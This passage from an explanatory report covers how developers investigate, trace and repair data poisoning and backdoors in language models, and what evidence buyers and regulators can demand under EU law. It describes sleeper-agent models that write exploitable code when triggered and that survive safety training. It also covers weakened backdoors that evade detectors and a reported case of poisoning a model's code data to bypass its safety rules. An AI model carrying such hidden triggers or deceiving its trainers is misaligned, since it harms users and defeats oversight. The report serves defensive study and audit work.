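A scanner's flag, a poisoned file in an old dataset or a user's report of a strange answer may raise suspicion that a model is poisoned, but none of these proves it. A bad answer can also come from a web page the model has just retrieved, or from an ordinary gap in its safety training. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person investigating a report doesn't know at first whether a trigger caused the failure.

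### Preserving evidence and limiting use

The developer should first save the exact prompt and answer, along with the system prompt, the sampling settings, any retrieved pages and, if the model was running as an agent, the log of its actions. A paraphrase in a support ticket isn't enough, because the method Gao and colleagues propose works from the exact wording of one reported failure. The developer should also keep untouched copies of the weights, datasets and training logs, and start repairs on a separate copy of the model, because a repair can suppress the behaviour before anyone has found its trigger.

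The next step is to try to reproduce the answer with web search turned off. A behaviour that appears in 1% of tries has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, so a few normal answers don't rule it out.

The developer can limit the model's use while it investigates. It can go back to an older version, withdraw an agent's permission to run commands, or reject inputs that resemble the suspicious one. Reese and colleagues suggest combining an input filter that needs little compute with slower work on the model itself. The developer should also check its version records for other models that share the suspect model's data or checkpoint. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so it has to warn the people who downloaded them.

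### Finding where the behaviour began

A developer that has a candidate trigger can search the training data for it. Otherwise, the developer can look for text that resembles the bad answer, or use the tracing methods that start from that answer. Finding one poisoned item is a reason to examine everything else from the same account, website or supplier.

A developer can also use saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 200 checkpoints, this takes about eight tests. This works only if the behaviour stays once it has appeared and the test works on every checkpoint. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained often showed their backdoor only after instruction tuning, so a developer may have to give each pretrained checkpoint the same short tuning before testing it.

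Checkpoints saved before the first one that fails the test may also have been trained on poisoned data. Suppose an attacker's 250 documents are spread evenly through a training run. By the halfway point, the model has trained on about 125 of them, but the backdoor may still be too weak to detect. To find a checkpoint from before the poisoning, the developer needs a record of the order in which the training program read the data.

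### Repair, return or retrain

| Option | What speaks for it | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the current model | It is quick, and it may be the only option for a downloaded model | The weights, and usually the trigger, the attacker's aim or some poisoned samples | The backdoor survives in a form the tests miss |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The model has never read the poison, if the checkpoint is early enough | Saved checkpoints, the reading order and a cleaned version of the later data | The checkpoint predates the behaviour but not the poison |
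| Retrain from the start | It removes the influence of every poisoned item the developer has found | The full dataset, the training recipe and enough computing power | Poison the developer missed goes back in |

The cost of fixing a poisoned model depends largely on the stage at which the poison entered. If it was in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the developer can clean the set and repeat the fine-tuning from the checkpoint saved before it began. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to repeat the most expensive part of the project.

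Retraining also fails when unidentified poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the same trigger again (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). If a developer had removed 150 of 250 poisoned items, the remaining 100 would have been too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in pretraining, but enough to plant the backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. Removing the whole suspect source is therefore safer than removing only the items that look bad.

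For an agent that can run commands, a repair makes more sense as a temporary measure while the developer prepares a clean checkpoint. A tested repair may be enough for a narrow model with little access.

### Further clean training

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. The best-known evidence against relying on this is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

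The team then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Reese and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so the model looked safer than it was.

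These cases were artificial, and critics can fairly object that they don't show how often the problem occurs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* acknowledges that the study neither shows deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves nor estimates how many malicious models are in circulation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) replies that planting the behaviour made the study a controlled test, and argues that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is unlikely to remove deception that arises unnoticed. That doesn't quite follow, since a backdoor built to last could be harder to remove than a habit a model picked up by accident. The study's use of planted backdoors is less of a problem for data poisoning, because poisoners also plant them on purpose. The more relevant difference is that Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning, while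 many poisoners supply only part of the data.

Later work mostly supports the narrower conclusion that clean training is unreliable if it never includes the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text, and the backdoors stayed intact. The same amount of training suppressed a backdoor when about 200 of the text samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. The clean run lasted only 20 steps, so it doesn't contradict the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw over 1,700 steps or more.

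### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that produce the bad behaviour. The traditional method switches off neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. This is difficult in language models because the neurons a backdoor relies on may also be needed for ordinary tasks.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method that searches for trigger-like inputs, then prunes the neurons most closely tied to their effect. On six open models, it cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms while pruning 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. After a 95% cut, an attack that had worked 60% of the time would still work 3% of the time.

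Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training items. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained without them. A common method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step:

new θ = θ + η∇L(poisoned items)

Here η is the step size, and L is the loss on the poisoned items. Unlearning adds the term that ordinary training subtracts, which makes the items less probable instead of more probable. Too many steps can damage the model's other abilities, since the loss has no upper limit.

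Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent to repair the summarisation models whose poisoned examples they had traced. It restored 85.3% of the models' normal behaviour on average, or 78% to 82% when attackers designed their poison with the defence in mind. It took a quarter to a sixth as much computing as full retraining. ROUGE, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches a reference, fell by less than 0.6%. The poison had also made the models copy more from their sources. The team measured copying separately, because ROUGE alone didn't show whether the repair had reversed this.

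The method needs the training data and a good list of poisoned items. Schoepf and Foster worked on the harder case where the developer has found only some of them. They reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee success. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had identified all the poison in an image classifier, and still found results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

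### Repair from one reported failure

Gao and colleagues' method works without the poisoned data or a list of triggers. For each token in the reported prompt, it measures how much a slight change to that token would alter the probability of the bad answer. It splits the tokens into two groups by this sensitivity and treats the more sensitive group as the trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those tokens, and penalises changes to the model's other behaviour. The training uses 300 vetted examples.

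The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five backdoors, including one of the sleeper-agent type, and four ordinary tasks. Averaged over the 20 combinations, these were the results:

| | Attack success | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97% | 80% |
| After Gao and colleagues' repair | 1% | 78% |

Ordinary fine-tuning left average attack success at 95%, and combining pruning with fine-tuning left it at 97%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that generate text by filling in masked words. After recovering the trigger, its method cut attack success from 95% to 1%, and the average usefulness score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

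These are large improvements, but the test conditions favored the method. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and the triggers were fixed words. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there may be no small set of tokens for the method to find. The method also needs a reported prompt that contains the trigger. If the model failed on that prompt for ordinary reasons, the repair may strengthen its refusals without removing any backdoor it has.

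### Planting one backdoor to remove another

A developer may know what a model did wrong without knowing what triggered it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) address this by planting a second backdoor with the same aim and a trigger they choose, then training the model to respond safely to that trigger. In their tests, removing the second backdoor also weakened the original. They also found that backdoors with the same aim changed the model's activations in similar ways, which would explain this effect.

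The unknown backdoors made models comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were an inserted string, a writing style or a sentence structure, and the ranges below cover all three trigger types. GPT-4o graded helpfulness from 0 to 10.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% to 93% | 1% to 7% | 5.0 to 5.3 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
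| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% to 88% | 1% to 3% | 5.1 to 5.2 | 5.1 to 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 55% to 87% | 0% to 1% | 4.6 | 4.0 to 4.2 |

Iwahana and colleagues found no substantial loss of ability, but the Mistral models lost roughly a tenth of their helpfulness score. Each result comes from a single run.

A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model, so the TrojAI programme combined both in one score, called fidelity:

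fidelity = (fall in attack success / attack success before) × (ability after / ability before)

For language models, TrojAI measured ability with a test of general knowledge. Using helpfulness instead gives these scores for the inserted-string backdoor in Llama:

| Repair | Attack success after | Helpfulness after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals | 58% | 5.40 | 0.32 |
| Pruning | 75% | 5.49 | 0.11 |
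| BEEAR, an earlier repair method | 8% | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | 1% | 5.44 | 1.01 |

BEEAR and training on refusals have similar scores, but BEEAR nearly removed the backdoor and left a model of little use, while training on refusals left a useful model with a working backdoor. A developer should therefore look at both parts of the score, backdoor removal and usefulness.

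The main weakness of the planted-backdoor method is that the defender must know the attacker's aim. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced an insult, removing it barely affected one that unlocked harmful answers. Bouger and colleagues found more transfer between backdoors with different aims, but it was inconsistent. They put eight backdoors into models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor for German, or one that changed letter case, also suppressed the backdoor for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

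Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoors too. Because removing one backdoor does not always remove others, this is better as an extra precaution than as a substitute for checking the data. The method is more promising after an incident, when developers can at least tell from the bad answer what the attacker was aiming for.

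### Why low attack success doesn't prove removal

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The methods in the TrojAI programme could reduce the threat, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone.

One reason is that a developer can measure attack success only with the triggers it knows. Suppose the attacker's mark in the toy spam filter has two parts, A and B, each with a weight of −4. The developer finds only A and trains the filter on correctly labelled spam that contains A until A's weight is zero.

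| Message | Total before repair | Total after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with A | 3 − 4 = −1, delivered | 3 + 0 = +3, blocked |
| Spam with A and B | 3 − 8 = −5, delivered | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, delivered |

In the developer's test, attack success falls from 100% to zero. The attacker's full mark still works every time.

Small tests add to the uncertainty. Iwahana and colleagues measured attack success on 99 harmful requests. A repaired model that passed all 99 could still have a true failure rate of 3%, since a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. A 3% failure rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

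A weakened backdoor can also be harder to detect. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), backdoors with low attack success consistently evaded four detectors, yet the models were still much easier to steer towards the attacker's target than clean ones. TrojAI's evidence is more mixed. On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. On large language models, four detectors had ranked every strongly backdoored model above every clean one. They did worse on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing.

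After a repair, the developer should test variations of the known trigger, other prompts that lead to the same behaviour, and the model's ordinary abilities. It should keep some of these tests out of the repair data, because a model can learn to pass the examples it was trained on. If the developer never found the true trigger, good results justify more confidence in the model, but they don't justify returning it to unrestricted use in a system where one failure could cause serious harm.

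## What a developer should be able to show

Most of the checks described so far require the training data, the weights or both. A hospital that pays for access to a model usually has neither, and the developer is unlikely to hand them over, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly for security. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poison that passes it. A buyer, auditor or regulator therefore needs evidence that a developer can provide without publishing its data.

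| What to ask for | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of sources | Which routes outsiders had into the data | Whether anyone used them |
| Change logs | Who changed a dataset, and when | Whether the data was already poisoned on arrival |
| Filter results on planted samples | How often the filters catch known kinds of poison | How they handle a new kind |
| Scan reports | That a particular scanner found nothing in particular weights | Backdoors that the scanner can't detect |
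| Access for outside testers | What independent people found with the access they had | Anything they couldn't see or had no time to test |

### Records of sources and changes

Although a list of source categories is the easiest item to disclose, it is the weakest evidence, because "web crawl" can mean billions of pages. A buyer can use it mainly to decide what to ask next. A developer who trains on user ratings should be able to state how much one account can contribute, and one who trains on machine-generated text should be able to name the model that generated it.

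ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to document where they got public training data and how they use it, because they will probably discover any poison only after training, "if at all". It also recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers report that a website carried hostile text from March to June, a developer with these records can check whether they copied the site in those months.

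A buyer can use the same records without seeing the dataset, by sending the developer a list of web addresses and asking which ones it trained on. TildeOpen's developers have already published an answer of this kind, stating that their pipeline excludes the Pravda network's domains. Even a truthful "no" covers only the addresses on the list, and because Pravda copies its articles from other outlets, the same text could have entered the dataset from another site.

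For changes made to data after collection, Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and transformation, requiring several people to approve edits, and keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite. They would also like a record of every training step, including the weights before and after it, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one copy takes up two terabytes, and copies from 100,000 steps would take up 200 petabytes. It is more realistic to ask developers for signed checkpoints saved at intervals.

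Training usually involves some randomness, so two honest runs can produce different weights. If an auditor repeats the training to verify the record and gets different weights, that doesn't prove tampering. Checking a released model is easier, because its weights no longer change. The developer can regularly compare the fingerprint of the model it is serving with that of the version it approved. If they match, the model hasn't been swapped, but the approved version could itself be poisoned.

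### Measuring a filter with planted samples

Banerjee and Aarne propose "canary testing", in which a developer plants known malicious samples that its filters should catch. They intend it as an alarm, since samples that get through may mean someone has tampered with the filter. An auditor could use the same method to measure the filters' recall without reading the training data. The auditor would write the samples, the developer would mix them into a separate copy of its raw data, and both would count how many survived filtering.

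The number of samples limits how high a recall the developer can claim. A filter with recall r catches all n samples with probability rⁿ. A filter with 99% recall would therefore catch all 300 samples in a test about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 supports a claim of only roughly 99% recall. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 samples without a miss. The developer should also report how much clean data the filter removed, because a filter that deletes everything would get a perfect score.

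Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison may not be enough. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, and assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total, can plant a backdoor. To get that many tokens past the filter, the attacker has to supply 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, which would raise the total to 420 million.

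Expressing the result as a percentage makes the filter look less useful than it is. The attacker now has to get 250,000 documents to the filter instead of 250. That is more than six times the number of Pravda pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl in November 2025. This would be hard for a lone commenter, but perhaps not for a state.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the filter catches unfamiliar poison as well as it catches the planted samples. Banerjee and Aarne describe a test by Draganov and colleagues in which a language model was given an exact description of how the attack worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. They also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalising from its training data, even though neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears there. A perfect score on ordinary planted samples would be no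 evidence that the filter could stop either attack.

### Scan reports and outside testers

A useful scan report identifies the exact weights and the scanner, and gives the share of backdoors planted in similar models that the scanner caught. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated tests on every checkpoint and keep a signed record of the results, data sources and training settings.

Outside testers reduce the need to trust the developer's own report, but only on what they can examine. Banerjee and Aarne consider it inadequate for national security to test a model only by questioning it, and would combine inspection of the weights with audits of the training data. "Independently tested" may mean only that someone sent prompts through an API, so a buyer should ask what the testers could see, how long they had, and whether they could publish their findings without the developer's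 approval.

They also propose exercises led by the US government. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models in replica training pipelines, since poisoning a real training run could ruin it. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how best to test poisoned pretraining data, because its effects have to survive all the later training. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. The results would be classified, with only anonymised lessons shared among the participating companies, so a private buyer would learn little about a particular model from the exercises.

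### How much ordinary security covers

Sherman argues that most risks to AI data are risks to data of any kind. NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already describe suitable controls, such as encryption, access limits and continuous monitoring. He makes exceptions for poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Banerjee and Aarne focus more on what is new, and argue that AI integrity lacks the kind of security framework that exists for keeping model weights secret.

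The two works disagree less than this suggests. Much of what Banerjee and Aarne propose for infrastructure is established security practice applied to datasets and weights. It can stop an intruder from altering a stored file, and a buyer can reasonably accept an ordinary security audit as evidence of that protection. But the audit wouldn't show whether the developer had collected a poisoned web page through its normal process. For that kind of poisoning, both works rely on data filters and model tests, which Banerjee and Aarne call significantly underdeveloped.

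Sherman's division is more practical for a buyer because it separates what a conventional security auditor can check from what requires a machine learning specialist.

### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses data poisoning in a clause reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers of high-risk AI systems must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

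These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Rule or standard | Who it concerns | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
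| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| ETSI's security standard | Developers and operators of AI systems | Published in December 2025 |
| Draft standard prEN 18282 | Providers of high-risk systems | Publication planned for January 2027 |

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that buys a high-risk system in early 2027 may therefore never be able to rely on the poisoning clause, and would do better to put equivalent duties in the contract.

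*Article 15* requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase describes someone who poisons a website or breaks into a server, but it fits poorly when the attacker is the model's publisher.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives August 2025 as the date for the cybersecurity requirement in Article 55. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which helps identify source categories but doesn't show whether any individual document is sound. The Act covers providers who place such models on the EU market, wherever those providers are located, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

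A regulator can demand evidence that a buyer can't. The EU's amendment lets the AI Office order companies to provide information and submit to inspections for the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses, and can fine a company for giving false or misleading information. A company therefore takes a greater risk by making a false statement about training data to the AI Office than by making it in a sales brochure.

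### What the standards add

The Act sets the goal, and technical standards are supposed to describe how to meet it. The most important draft for poisoning is *prEN 18282*, from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and another set for model poisoning. It also has requirements for testing a system's resistance to poisoning. The draft allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if the technical documentation justifies the replacement, so an auditor should read the justifications as well as the list of measures.

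The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. To speed up work on the Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so experts may already know of weaknesses in the first edition when it appears.

A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first citation came in October 2026, for a standard on quality management. ETSI's standard is further from that status, since the Estonian standards body EVS (2025) lists it as linked to no directive or regulation. A buyer can still require it in a contract. Besides the records of sources, ETSI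 requires developers to publish fingerprints of the model components they share and to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. It recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

In the United States, Banerjee and Aarne would have NIST write voluntary standards with three levels of protection, defined by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attacker's people | Attacker's budget |
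|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000, for several years | Up to about $1 billion |

Levels like these would make developers' claims easier to compare. They suit break-ins better than poisoned web pages, though, because attackers at any level can generate a few hundred documents for very little money. Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where developers and security agencies would share reports of attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for such a centre, but for critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include the developers, with legal protection that lets companies warn one another about poisoning without breaking competition law.

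### Suspicion about a model's origin

It can be reasonable for a buyer to distrust a model because of the country its developer is in, since a government might pressure the developer, and a foreign customer may have no practical way to audit or sue the company. But these are reasons to think someone could have poisoned the model, not evidence that anyone did.

Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In 2025, they say, users could exploit the poisoning to bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as established, but they cite an account that Pliny helped to write. If the account is right, the poison in a Chinese model came from one outsider, who could have reached an American model in the same way.

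Political bias alone doesn't prove that a model was poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because an evaluator can ask many political questions, though people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Detecting a bias doesn't reveal its cause, as Haselhorst and colleagues found with Qwen2.5. The developer may have chosen it, or the model may have learned it from state media written without AI in mind.

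Better evidence of poisoning would be a hostile document in the training records, an unauthorised entry in a change log, or a trigger that works on the suspect model but not on a clean version of it. A buyer who has none of these can still reject a model for lack of assurance, and should hold domestic developers to the same standard.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This would help if an insider had poisoned one company's model, but it would help less against poisoned web pages, which the companies may all have collected, as the shared malicious domains in *Scam2Prompt* suggest.
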